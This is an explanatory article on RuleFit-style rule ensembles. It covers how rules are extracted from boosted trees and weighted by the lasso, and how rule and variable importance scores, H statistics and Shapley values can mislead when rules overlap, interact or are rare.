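# Ranked rule ensembles: what rule importance scores reveal about the conditions a model relies on, and where they mislead

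## How a rule ensemble is built and how its rules are ranked

A rule ensemble is a predictive model made of weighted if-then rules. Each rule combines a few conditions on the inputs, such as "older than 65 and admitted as an emergency". A rule "fires", taking the value 1, when all its conditions hold, and has the value 0 otherwise. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each rule's value by its weight and adds the products to a constant. Researchers use rule ensembles mostly on tables of data, such as patient records or survey answers, when they want a model they can read that is nearly as accurate as a large black-box model. Friedman and Popescu (2008) set out the standard method, RuleFit, and an importance score for every rule in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*.

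Software for these models usually prints the rules in descending order of that score, so people tend to read them from the top. The top rules may or may not be the conditions the model relies on, depending on how the rules are generated, what the score measures, and which model or real-world process the reader wants to understand.

### From trees to rules

RuleFit takes its rules from decision trees. A decision tree starts with all the training cases in one node, the root, and splits them in two by a condition on a single input. Each child node may split again. Nodes that do not split are leaves, and the tree predicts the same value for every case in a leaf, usually the average outcome of the training cases there.

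In a tutorial for psychologists, Fokkema and Strobl (2019), in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data*, draw a small tree with three leaves. The root splits on an input x₁ at the value 8. Cases above 8 fall into a leaf with the prediction 9. The others split again on x₂ at the value 10, into a leaf with the prediction 2 (x₂ at most 10) and a leaf with the prediction 5 (x₂ above 10). RuleFit turns every node except the root into a rule, by joining the conditions on the path that leads to it:

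- x₁ > 8
- x₁ ≤ 8
- x₁ ≤ 8 and x₂ ≤ 10
- x₁ ≤ 8 and x₂ > 10

The root gives no rule because such a rule would fire on every case. A binary tree with t leaves has t − 1 splits, and each split creates two nodes, so the tree yields 2(t − 1) rules. The tree here yields four, and a tree with six leaves yields ten.

With suitable weights, these rules reproduce the tree. Fokkema and Strobl take the leaf with the prediction 5 as the baseline, so the constant is 5, the rule "x₁ ≤ 8 and x₂ ≤ 10" gets the weight −3 and the rule "x₁ > 8" gets +4. They could also start from 2 and add 3 and 7 for the other two leaves, or start from 9 and subtract 7 and 4. All three versions give the same predictions with different weights. A tree therefore supplies the conditions but not their weights, which have to be set in a separate fitting step.

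A single tree rarely predicts well, so RuleFit takes its rules from several hundred trees, grown in sequence by boosting. The procedure starts with the best constant prediction. At each step it draws a random part of the training data, fits a small tree that reduces the remaining error on that part, and adds a small fraction of the new tree's prediction to the running prediction. With squared error, this amounts to fitting each tree to the residuals left by the earlier trees. The fraction controls how strongly earlier trees influence later ones. At zero they have no influence, and Friedman and Popescu had found in earlier experiments that values near 0.01 worked best.

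Tree size limits the length of the rules, since a tree with t leaves cannot produce a rule with more than t − 1 conditions. Friedman and Popescu draw the number of leaves at random around a chosen average, which mixes many short rules with a few long ones. Fokkema and Strobl use the R package *pre*, which Fokkema (2017) describes in detail. By default, it instead stops every tree at a depth of three, so a rule has at most three conditions. Once the trees are grown, RuleFit drops their predictions and keeps only the conditions.

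### Weighting and thinning the rules

The fitted model has the form

F(x) = a₀ + Σ aₖ rₖ(x) + Σ bⱼ lⱼ(xⱼ)

where each rₖ is a rule with coefficient aₖ, and each lⱼ is one of the original inputs with coefficient bⱼ. The inputs enter as linear terms because rules are poor at straight lines: a steady rise has to be built from many small steps, each of them a rule. To limit the pull of outliers, lⱼ holds the most extreme values of an input (typically 2.5% at either end) at a fixed cut-off. Friedman and Popescu tested the addition on simulated data with a strong nonlinear dependence on five inputs and a linear one on thirty others. Rules and linear terms together predicted better than either did alone.

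The coefficients come from lasso regression, which minimises

Σ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ · ( Σ |aₖ| + Σ |bⱼ| )

The first sum is the prediction error over the training cases, measured by a loss function L. The second part is a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and λ sets its strength. As a coefficient moves away from zero, the penalty grows at a constant rate of λ per unit. If a rule cannot reduce the error at least that fast, its coefficient stays at exactly zero and the rule drops out of the model.

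The length of the final list depends partly on the analyst's choice of the penalty λ. Friedman and Popescu choose the value with the lowest estimated error on new data. In their accuracy tests, 500 trees of six leaves gave 5,000 candidate rules, of which about a tenth, or some 500, typically kept a nonzero coefficient. That is far too many to read without a ranking. Fokkema prefers a stronger penalty that keeps the estimated error within one standard error of the minimum, which gives shorter lists.

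The ranking also depends on whether the rules are rescaled before fitting. Users of the lasso commonly rescale all predictors to the same standard deviation so that the penalty treats them alike, but Friedman and Popescu leave the rules unscaled. A rule with support s, the share of training cases on which it fires, has a standard deviation of √(s(1−s)). This is 0.5 for a rule that fires on half the cases and about 0.1 for one that fires on 1% or 99% of them. To shift predictions by the same typical amount, the very rare or very common rule needs a coefficient about five times as large, so its penalty is about five times as heavy. Friedman and Popescu want this effect because the coefficient of such a rule rests on the handful of cases where it fires, or where it does not, and would vary a good deal with chance. Their reasoning is sound for prediction, but leaving the rules unscaled puts a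 rare but powerful condition at a disadvantage even before the rules are scored, which matters to someone who wants to know whether the model contains one.

The linear terms are rescaled to a standard deviation of 0.4, roughly the average for rules whose supports are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (the exact average is π/8, or about 0.39). This gives a linear term about the same chance of selection as a typical rule.

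Classification needs only a different loss. Friedman and Popescu code the two classes as −1 and 1, clip F(x) to that range and square its distance from the true class. A mislabelled case can then add at most 4 to the total loss, however extreme the prediction. Kanamori (2023), in *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble*, gives the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yF)), the more common choice today, and predicts the class from the sign of the weighted sum. With more than two classes, *SR4-Fit* (2026), a relative of RuleFit, grows a separate forest for each class against all the others.

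Under the logistic loss, the coefficients and the scores built on them are changes in log-odds. Fokkema and Strobl predict whether people with depression will still have a depressive disorder two years later. For one respondent, the constant of −0.218 and the coefficients of the four rules that fire add up to log-odds of 0.335, which is a probability of 0.583. The same coefficient changes that probability by different amounts depending on which other rules fire.

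### The scores

RuleFit's importance score for a rule is the size of its coefficient times its standard deviation:

rule score = |a| · √(s(1−s))

A rule takes only the values 0 and 1, so its mean and the mean of its square are both s. Its variance is therefore s − s², or s(1−s), and its standard deviation is the square root of this. Multiplying the rule's coefficient by its standard deviation gives the coefficient the rule would have if it were rescaled to unit variance, a usual way of comparing predictors in a linear model. For a linear term, the score is |b| times the standard deviation of lⱼ.

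The score combines how far a rule moves the prediction with how much the rule's value varies from case to case. A rule that fires on every case scores zero because it doesn't distinguish between cases. A rule that fires on one case in a thousand and moves the prediction by 10 units scores 0.32, which ranks it below a rule that fires on half the cases and moves the prediction by one unit, for a score of 0.5. The score therefore puts rare conditions at a disadvantage, in addition to the one the penalty already creates.

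The depression model, fitted to 682 people, retains six rules. The highest-ranked rule applies to people whose symptom severity exceeds 10 and who had symptoms for more than 26.3% of the preceding four years. It has a coefficient of 0.246, a standard deviation of 0.494 and a score of 0.121. The lowest-ranked rule has a score of 0.002. All six standard deviations lie between 0.477 and 0.500, so ranking the rules by score gives the same order as ranking them by coefficient.

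A global score averages over everyone, and Friedman and Popescu add a local one for a single case x:

local score = |a| · |r(x) − s|

A rule's local score for x is how much the prediction for x would change if one deleted the rule and adjusted the constant to keep the average prediction the same. The score is |a|(1−s) when the rule fires and |a|s when it does not, where a is the rule's coefficient and s is the share of training cases in which it fires. A rule therefore scores higher in whichever case is rarer, firing or not firing. The score is deliberately symmetric because replacing a rule by its opposite ("65 or younger" for "older than 65") gives an equivalent model, so the two rules should score the same.

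Friedman and Popescu define a regional score as the plain average of a rule's local scores over a chosen group, such as the cases with the highest predictions or all members of one class. Over the whole training set, this average is 2|a|s(1−s), whereas the global score is the root-mean-square of the local scores. The plain average gives rare rules even less weight, so a regional score taken over all the data can rank the rules differently from the global score.

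For example, a hypothetical ensemble predicts the length of a hospital stay in days from a constant of 4 and three rules. Patient A is 90, lives alone, has kidney disease and came in as an emergency. Patient B is 50, lives with a partner, has healthy kidneys and came in for planned surgery. Two of the rules apply to A and add 2 and 4 days, so the prediction is 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 days. The third applies to B and subtracts 1.5 days, so the prediction is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 days.

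| Rule | a | s | Standard deviation | Rule score | Local score, A | Local score, B | Average, longest tenth | Average, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older than 65 | +2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Emergency admission and kidney disease | +4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| Aged 85 or under and lives with someone | −1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

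The kidney rule tops the global ranking at 1.2. By the plain average over all patients, it falls to 0.72, behind the age rule. It has by far the highest score among the tenth of patients with the longest predicted stays, because those are exactly the patients on whom it fires. Patients it covers have predicted stays of at least 6.5 days, and all others have at most 6. (The 0.75 for the household rule assumes that it fires on half of this group.) For patient A, the household rule scores 1.2 even though it does not fire, because it takes 1.5 days off most patients' predicted stays but not A's.

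Inputs can be ranked as well as rules. An input's score is the score of its linear term plus an equal share of the score of every rule that mentions it, so each input in a two-input rule gets half of that rule's score. In the hospital model, age gets the full score of the age rule and half that of the household rule, 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3. Type of admission and kidney disease get 0.6 each, and household gets 0.3. Age is therefore the most important input, even though the most important rule does not mention it. If the model also had a linear term for age of 0.02 days per year, and age had a standard deviation of 15 years, age would gain another 0.3. The same calculation works for a single patient, using local scores instead of global ones. For patient A, admission and kidney disease get 1.8 each, age 1.6 and household 0.6.

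Dividing a rule's score equally is a convention that the data don't determine, and implementations apply it differently. Friedman and Popescu divide the score equally among the rule's inputs. The version of the R package that Fokkema describes divides it equally among the conditions, so a rule "older than 65, at most 85, and kidney disease" gives age two thirds of the score instead of half. Two programs can therefore rank the inputs of the same fitted model differently.

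### Later methods in the same family

Several later methods keep the idea of mining trees for rules and change how they extract or select them.

*Node harvest* (Meinshausen, 2010) takes nodes from randomised trees and gives them non-negative weights that add up to 1 across the nodes containing any given training case. Its prediction for a case is the weighted average of the mean outcomes in the nodes the case falls into. Most weights are zero, even without a lasso penalty.

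*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) grows a random forest, a large set of trees fitted independently on random parts of the data. It allows splits only at a few fixed quantiles of each input, typically ten. It ranks rules by how often they appear across the trees, keeps those above a threshold and averages them with equal weight. One of its rules for Titanic passengers gives a survival rate of 19% for men and 74% for everyone else. A rule's rank reflects how often the trees find its condition, not how much it changes the prediction.

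*Tree Ensembles with Rule Structured Horseshoe Regularization* (Nalenz and Villani, 2018) introduces HorseRule, which combines boosted rules with rules from random forests. It replaces RuleFit's lasso with a Bayesian prior that shrinks weak rules heavily and strong ones very little. Nalenz and Villani object to RuleFit's hidden penalty on rare rules, so they standardise the rules and build an explicit preference for short, common rules into the prior, where the analyst can adjust it.

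*FIRE* (Liu and Mazumder, 2023) takes its rules only from the leaves of the trees. It replaces the lasso because the lasso selects poorly among highly correlated rules, and it adds a second penalty that favours neighbouring leaves of the same tree. The chosen rules then share conditions, so a reader has fewer conditions to take in.

In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) use a single optimisation to choose how many rules to keep and how much to prune each one. On American survey data on household income, a boosted ensemble equivalent to 32,000 rules explained 55% of the variance in new cases. Ten rules extracted from it explained 50%, and one small decision tree explained 28%.

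### What a ranking may describe

A ranked list of rules may describe the ensemble's own formula, another model that the ensemble imitates, or the process that produced the data. Readers do not always interpret the list the same way, and each interpretation needs separate evidence.

In an example from Kanamori, a RuleFit model with eight rules, fitted to census records, predicts whether a person earns less than $50,000. It is right for 83.0% of new cases. Six of its rules include a condition on marital status.

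The list can be checked directly if it is read as a description of the formula. Kanamori's sample case is a divorced man of 39 with a high-school education. Six rules fire on him, and their weights sum to 2.232, which is above zero, so the model predicts the lower income. If his marital status is changed to married and everything else stays the same, four of those rules stop firing and the sum drops to 0.815. The predicted class stays the same, but the model's output changes, and in that sense the model relies on his marital status. In general, a model relies on a condition if changing whether the condition holds, with the rest fixed, changes its output. A learned constraint is a condition on the inputs, acquired in training, under which a model changes its output. Every rule with a nonzero coefficient is a candidate for one, but overlapping rules can cancel or duplicate each other, and then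 the scores need more careful interpretation.

Suppose the income labels had come from another model, such as a lender's neural network or a language model answering questions about each person. The ensemble would then be a surrogate, a readable model fitted to imitate another model's outputs. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the original. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, used RuleFit, SIRUS and node harvest as surrogates, among twelve methods for explaining random forests. All three grow new trees on the forest's predictions and do not use the forest's own splits. Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that high fidelity does not imply that the surrogate and the original use similar decision structures. In their comparison, over 11 simulated settings and 67 benchmark data sets, the methods that best matched a forest's predictions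 were not always the ones that best matched its use of variables.

This can happen with the census data, which have one column for marital status and another for household role, such as husband or wife. The two largely overlap, so a network that used only household role and a surrogate that used only marital status could agree on nearly everyone. The surrogate's ranking would then be accurate for the surrogate but wrong about the network. A high fidelity figure would not reveal the mistake, because it compares outputs only on people in the data, few of whom have one attribute without the other.

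Many users want the list to describe the world. Liu and colleagues offer their rules as a way to uncover relationships between the inputs and the outcome, and Bénard and colleagues have in mind engineers who need to understand why a production line makes some faulty parts. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends RuleFit to biomedical scientists who want something like a diagnostic flowchart. For these uses, the ensemble has to be accurate, and its rules should be stable, meaning that they reappear when the model is fitted again to new data. Friedman and Popescu add that the scores reflect influence on the true relationship only to the extent that the coefficient estimates are accurate. Even then, the relationship is predictive and may not be causal. The census model predicts lower incomes for people who are not married, and it would do so whether marriage raises income,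 income makes marriage more likely, or age affects both.

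## What the formulas show when rules overlap or interact

The scores can mislead even a reader who asks only about the ensemble's own formula. RuleFit scores each rule separately, but a prediction adds up all the rules that fire. When those rules overlap, the resulting errors can be large, and they can be calculated in simple examples.

### Rules that cancel or duplicate each other

Suppose an input x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model consists of two rules:

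F(x) = I(x > 0.50) − I(x > 0.51)

Here I(…) is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The rules fire on 50% and 49% of cases, so each has a score of about 0.5. Below 0.50 neither rule fires, and above 0.51 both fire and their contributions cancel. The output is therefore nonzero only between the two cut-offs, where 1% of cases fall. The output's standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.10.

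The scores miss this because they leave out how the rules vary together. The variance of a weighted sum of rules is

Var(F) = Σ aₖ² sₖ(1−sₖ) + 2 Σ aₖaₗ (sₖₗ − sₖsₗ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of rules and sₖₗ is the share of cases on which both rules of a pair fire. The first sum is just the squared rule scores. The bracket in the second is the covariance, which is positive when two rules fire together more often than they would by chance. In the example the squared scores add up to 0.50, and the covariance term is 2 × 1 × (−1) × (0.49 − 0.50 × 0.49) = −0.49. That leaves a variance of 0.01.

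Each score correctly measures something narrower, which Friedman and Popescu describe as the influence of each term after accounting for the others in the ensemble. If one deletes the rule "x > 0.50", adjusts the constant and keeps the other rule, predictions shift by a typical 0.5, because the remaining rule now lowers the output whenever x is above 0.51. The error is to treat a term's influence as the influence of its condition. Moving x from 0.4 to 0.7 changes whether it exceeds 0.50 but leaves the prediction unchanged.

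One reply is that the lasso makes such pairs expensive. A pair with coefficients +a and −a adds 2λa to the penalty but changes predictions only in the sliver. Suppose the sliver holds n training cases, whose outcomes average h more than the rest of the model predicts. With squared error, the part of the total that depends on a is

n(h − a)² + 2λa

which is smallest at a = h − λ/n, or at zero if h is below λ/n. With 100 cases in the sliver, λ = 50 and a bump of 1.5, the pair enters the model with coefficients +1 and −1. A single rule "x between 0.50 and 0.51" would cost half as much, so the lasso would prefer it, but it is a candidate only if some tree splits twice on x along one path. A cancelling pair can therefore survive when the data contain a real bump and the trees offer no cheaper way to describe it.

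The documentation of *xrf*, another R package for RuleFit, includes an example that uses single-split trees to predict from capital gains alone whether a person in the census data earns more than $50,000. Leaving aside coefficients that are zero to eight decimal places, the fitted model has eight rules, all of the form "capital gain below some cut-off". One adds 2.76 to the log-odds when the gain is below $3,120, and another subtracts 1.84 when it is below $3,048. All eight rules fire for a gain below $3,048. Their coefficients sum to −5.1, although their absolute values sum to 13.4, and the resulting log-odds are −1.36. For gains of $7,566 or more, where none of the rules fires, the log-odds are 3.76. The model therefore gives people with small capital gains a lower chance of a high income, but someone who read only the +2.76 rule would conclude the opposite.

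The package can cut overlapping rules into separate intervals and fit those instead, so that only one rule applies to each gain. The result is easier to read, but it is a different model because the penalty now acts on different coefficients. The log-odds for low gains stay almost the same, at −1.35, but for gains between $5,316 and $7,074 they fall from 0.16 to −1.01.

Overlap can also make a condition look weaker than it is. Friedman and Popescu fitted RuleFit to 506 neighbourhoods of Boston to predict the median house value. Two of the highest-ranked rules are nearly identical:

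- more than 6.62 rooms and nitric oxide below 0.67: +$2,260, score 35
- more than 6.64 rooms and nitric oxide below 0.67: +$1,300, score 19

Almost every neighbourhood that satisfies one rule satisfies the other, and the two together add $3,560 to its prediction. Putting the published coefficients and supports into the variance formula gives the pair a joint score of about 53, on a scale where the top term has 100. That would rank the pair, which describes large houses in cleaner air, second in the model, behind only the linear term for the percentage of lower-status residents. In the published ranking, the two rules are fourth and eighth.

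### One function, several lists

Two lists of rules can look quite different and still give the same prediction for every case. Let A and B be conditions that each hold for half of all cases, independently of each other. Their exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of them holds and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to write it as a rule ensemble:

| Rules | Rule scores, in order | Variable score of A | Variable score of B | Lasso penalty |
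|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B − 2(A and B) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4λ |
| A + (B and not A) − (A and B) | 0.50, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 3λ |
| (A and not B) + (B and not A) | 0.43, 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 2λ |

A rule's standard deviation depends on its support. It is 0.5 for a single condition and √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433 for a combination of two, which fires on a quarter of cases. In the top row, "A and B" has a coefficient of −2, so its score is 0.87. Half of that goes to A, in addition to the 0.5 from A's own rule. In the bottom row, A gets half of 0.433 twice. The middle row is the oddest because A scores more than twice as high as B, although the function treats them exactly alike. All the rules in that row could come from one tree that happened to split on A before B.

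If all the rules are among the candidates, the lasso favours the bottom row and the ensemble 1 − (A and B) − (neither A nor B) equally. Both have a penalty of 2λ, because the constant is not penalised. The rules in the bottom row describe the situations that raise the output, while those in the other ensemble describe the situations that lower it.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues found the same ambiguity in models that add the separate effects of two inputs to a term for their interaction (*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, 2019). They write one function of two yes-or-no inputs in four ways, each suggesting a different interpretation. For example, "and" and "or" are each the sum of a constant, equal separate effects of the two inputs, and a multiple of exclusive-or. The multiples differ only in sign, even though "and" and "or" look like different kinds of interaction.

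Their remedy is to move everything that a single input can express out of the joint term. One writes the joint term as a table, with a row for each range of one input and a column for each range of the other. One subtracts the average of each row and adds it to the separate effect of the row's input, does the same for the columns, and repeats until all the averages are zero. The predictions never change. The result is the functional ANOVA, a unique division of a function into a constant, the effects of single inputs, and what remains for pairs and larger groups. (For fair yes-or-no conditions it coincides with the Fourier expansion of the function.)

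For a single rule with two independent conditions, the division has a simple form. If A holds with probability p and B with probability q, and each letter is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, then

(A and B) = pq + q(A − p) + p(B − q) + (A − p)(B − q)

The second term depends only on A, the third only on B, and the last is their interaction. For any of the three lists for exclusive-or, this calculation gives A and B no separate effects and attributes all the variation to their interaction.

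Lengerich and colleagues stress that the division between individual and interaction effects depends on the population as well as the formula. If B holds for 90% of cases instead of half, switching A on lowers the average exclusive-or of A and B from 0.9 to 0.1. A now has a large negative effect of its own, although the model is unchanged.

Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) apply the procedure to whole tree ensembles in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*. They first add together all the leaves that use the same inputs, which would merge the two Boston rules above into one joint effect of rooms and air quality. The reader then sees curves for single inputs and heat maps for pairs instead of the rules. They limit the trees to depth three because the tables for four or more inputs quickly become too large to process.

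### How credit reaches the inputs

Variable scores have two further weaknesses, and one example from Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, exhibits both. It compares two models of three independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution:

F = X₁ + I(X₁ < −1) + I(X₂ < 3 and X₃ ≥ 0)

G = X₁ + I(X₃ ≥ 0)

In G, the score of X₁ is the standard deviation of its linear term, which is 1. F has an extra rule that fires on the lowest 15.9% of X₁ values. The rule's standard deviation is 0.37, so the score rises to 1.37. But the rule adds 1 where the linear term is most negative, which reduces the effect of X₁. The covariance between the two terms is −0.242, so the variance of their sum is 1 + 0.133 − 0.484 = 0.650. The standard deviation of the actual effect of X₁ therefore falls from 1 to 0.81, even though the score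 rises.

A local score has the same fault, because it adds the absolute values of the contributions. At X₁ = −1.5, the linear term contributes −1.5 to the prediction and the rule contributes +0.84, so X₁ lowers the prediction by 0.66, but its local score is 1.5 + 0.84 = 2.34.

The other weakness is that the formulas divide each rule's score equally among its conditions. A standard normal value is below 3 in 99.87% of cases, so the condition "X₂ < 3" is almost always true. The rule that combines it with "X₃ ≥ 0" gives the same value as "X₃ ≥ 0" alone in more than 99.9% of cases. The rule's score is 0.50, and X₂ and X₃ get 0.25 each, even though the condition on X₂ barely affects the rule's value. In G, X₃ gets the full 0.50 and X₂ gets nothing.

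Spadaccini and colleagues point out that removing the absolute values from the scores would let opposing terms cancel but would not make the division fairer. Idle conditions can easily occur in practice, because a RuleFit rule includes every split on the path to its node, even those that made little difference to the prediction.

### Rare rules

Cancellation and unequal contributions arise from combining terms, but the score's bias against rare rules can mislead even when no other rule in the model uses the same inputs. A rule with a coefficient of 5 and 1% support scores 0.50, the same as a rule with a coefficient of 1 and 50% support. When the support s is small, the score is close to |a|√s, where a is the coefficient, so a rule that is a hundred times rarer needs a coefficient ten times as large to get about the same score.

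One rule in the Boston model adds $10,100 to the predicted house value for neighbourhoods very close to the employment centres, with a high pupil-teacher ratio and few lower-status residents. It applies to five neighbourhoods, all in Back Bay and Beacon Hill. Its coefficient is more than four times that of the rule for at least 6.62 rooms and clean air, but their importance scores are almost equal, at 36 and 35.

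Local scores correct this, but only for readers who look at the right cases. In those five neighbourhoods, the rare rule has a local score of 10.1 × 0.99 = 10.0, against 2.26 × 0.77 = 1.7 for the other rule wherever that one fires. In the remaining 501 neighbourhoods, the rare rule scores 0.1. A regional score over the highest or lowest predictions reveals a rare rule that pushes predictions to an extreme, but would miss one that moves a middling prediction to another middling value. Sorting by coefficient alone, as one later method does, moves rare rules up the list but also promotes rules whose coefficients were estimated from a handful of noisy cases.

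Local scores don't account for cancellation between rules. In the model with cut-offs 0.50 and 0.51, the two rules have local scores of 0.50 and 0.51 for a case with x = 0.7, but their combined contribution relative to the average is −0.01.

### Partial dependence and the H statistic

Two inputs interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. An ensemble can contain such an interaction only if some rule names both inputs. Friedman and Popescu warn, however, that a rule such as "emergency admission and kidney disease" does not prove that the model treats the combination as special, because several rules that name both inputs can combine to weaken the interaction or remove it.

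The simplest case is the ensemble (A and B) + (A and not B), which equals A, so B has no effect on the output. Yet each rule has a score of 0.43. Both rules contain A and B, and each variable also scores 0.43.

To find the interactions that remain, one has to examine the whole formula, and Friedman and Popescu do so through partial dependence. The partial dependence of a model on an input is its average prediction when one sets that input to a given value for every case and leaves all other inputs as they are in the data. One can do the same for a pair of inputs. After shifting each function so that its mean is zero, call them F_A, F_B and F_AB. If A and B do not interact, F_AB equals F_A + F_B everywhere. The H statistic measures the shortfall:

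H² = Σ (F_AB − F_A − F_B)² / Σ F_AB²

Both sums run over the cases in the data. H² is the share of the variation in the joint function that the separate functions do not reproduce.

For the rule "A and B", where the conditions are independent and each is true half the time, setting A to true gives an average prediction of 0.5, and setting it to false gives 0. F_A is therefore +0.25 or −0.25, and so is F_B. For exclusive-or, the average is 0.5 whichever value A takes, so F_A and F_B are always zero.

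| A | B | "And": F_AB | "And": F_A + F_B | "And": remainder | Exclusive-or: F_AB | Exclusive-or: F_A + F_B | Exclusive-or: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| true | false | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| false | true | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| false | false | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

For "and", the mean square is 0.0625 for the remainder and 0.1875 for F_AB, so H² = 1/3. For exclusive-or, both mean squares are 0.25, so H² = 1. All three ways of writing exclusive-or give this result because H depends only on the model's predictions. For (A and B) + (A and not B), H² = 0.

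A rule that names two inputs can thus be anything from a strong interaction to almost none. If its conditions are independent and hold with probabilities p and q, the same calculation gives

H² = (1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The value is 0.82 for two conditions that each hold for 10% of cases, and 0.05 for two that each hold for 90%. It is about 0.001 for the rule "X₂ < 3 and X₃ ≥ 0", which is reasonable because one of the rule's conditions has almost no effect.

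Friedman and Popescu define similar statistics for one input against all the others and for three inputs at once. In the Boston data, they found that the number of rooms interacts with air quality and with the pupil-teacher ratio, and that the share of lower-status residents interacts with air quality and with distance to employment. They found no evidence of any three-way interaction involving rooms or lower-status residents. Yet the two highest-ranked rules with three inputs each include one of these two inputs. Someone reading only the ranked list would probably have reported both rules as three-way interactions.

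H can also mislead because it is a fraction, which can be large when the variation it divides by is tiny. If A and B agree on 99% of cases, their exclusive-or is nonzero on only 1% and has a standard deviation of 0.10, but H² is still 1. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes a simulated data set in which H indicated strong interactions among pure noise inputs, most of which disappeared when only the numerator was used. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a boosted model of similar data in which H ranked two pairs of irrelevant inputs above the true interacting pair. Friedman and Popescu foresaw this problem and suggested dividing by the variation of the whole model when only influential interactions are of interest.

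Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Setting one input for every case and leaving the rest unchanged creates combinations that rarely occur, such as census records of unmarried people whose household role is "husband". The model's output for these may be arbitrary, and *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that H inherits this weakness from partial dependence. H can then exceed 1, according to *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of an online book on interpretable machine learning, in which case it can't be read as a share of variation. The chapter also recommends plotting the joint partial dependence, because H gives the strength of an interaction but not its shape.

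There is no agreed value of the interaction statistic H above which an interaction counts as strong, so Friedman and Popescu calibrate H against artificial data. They fit a model whose rules each use only one input, so it cannot contain interactions. They then shuffle the model's errors and add them back to its predictions, which gives new outcomes with realistic noise but no interactions. They fit a full ensemble to these outcomes, compute H, and repeat the process to learn how large H becomes by chance. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes the same procedure in the R package *pre*.

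Even a clear result describes the fitted model, and Friedman and Popescu point out that a highly accurate model can contain interactions that are absent from the process behind the data. If an outcome has a curved relationship with one input, rules that combine that input with a close correlate may approximate the curve just as well as rules that use it alone. Friedman and Popescu therefore grow the trees with a bonus for splitting again on an input that the path already uses, so close correlates appear together in the same rule less often.

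### Shapley values of the whole model

Partial dependence and H describe the model over all cases. To credit the inputs for a single prediction, Spadaccini and colleagues replace RuleFit's variable scores with Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a payoff among players. The calculation starts from the average prediction and reveals the case's inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the resulting change in the expected prediction. That change depends on the order in which the inputs are revealed, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

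For the rule "A and B", with independent conditions of probability p and q, there are only two orders. If A comes first, the expected value of the rule moves from pq to qA, a change of q(A − p). If A comes after B, it moves from pB to AB, a change of B(A − p). The Shapley value of A is the average of the two:

φ_A = (A − p)(q + B)/2

If A and B each hold half the time, and both hold in this case, each gets 0.375. The total of 0.75 takes the prediction from its average of 0.25 up to 1. The formula can also be written as q(A − p) + ½(A − p)(B − q), which shows that A gets all of its separate effect and half of the pure interaction. Yang and colleagues use the general version of this result, in which an input also gets a third of every three-way interaction it is part of, and so on. Equal division is therefore defensible for the part of a rule that no single input can explain, but RuleFit applies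 it to the whole rule.

Shapley values are usually slow to compute, but they are easy to compute for rules. The value for a sum of terms is the sum of the terms' values, so each rule can be handled separately. Spadaccini and colleagues derive a formula that compares the case of interest with every case in the data. Each comparison counts the conditions that only the case of interest meets (u) and those that only the comparison case meets (v). If both cases fail the same condition, no mixture of the two can make the rule fire, and the comparison contributes zero. Otherwise, each input in the first group of conditions gets (u−1)!v!/(u+v)! and each input in the second gets −u!(v−1)!/(u+v)!. The formula averages these amounts over all comparisons and multiplies by the rule's coefficient.

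The signs survive until the end, so opposite effects cancel as they do in the prediction. Here is what that does to the earlier examples, with the standard deviation of an input's Shapley values as its overall importance:

| Model | Input | RuleFit variable score | Standard deviation of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(x > 0.50) − I(x > 0.51) | x | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| A + B − 2(A and B) | A | 0.93 | 0.25 |
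| (A and not B) + (B and not A) | A | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| (A and B) + (A and not B) | B | 0.43 | 0 |
| F, with the dampening rule | X₁ | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| F, with the idle condition | X₂ | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| F, with the idle condition | X₃ | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Exclusive-or now gets the same answer however one writes it, and the idle condition no longer gets credit. Shapley values also have a statistical advantage because they can be positive or negative. RuleFit's scores cannot be negative, so an interval of plausible scores lies above zero even for a useless input, and one cannot use it to test whether the input matters.

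Shapley values do not solve the problem of rare rules. A rule with a coefficient of 5 and a support of 1% has about the same standard deviation as one with a coefficient of 1 and a support of 50%, so an overall ranking of Shapley values can also hide the rare rule's large effect on the few cases it covers. That effect is visible only in the values for individual cases. The version that Spadaccini and colleagues use can also create unrealistic combinations of correlated inputs, because it mixes values from different cases, as partial dependence does.

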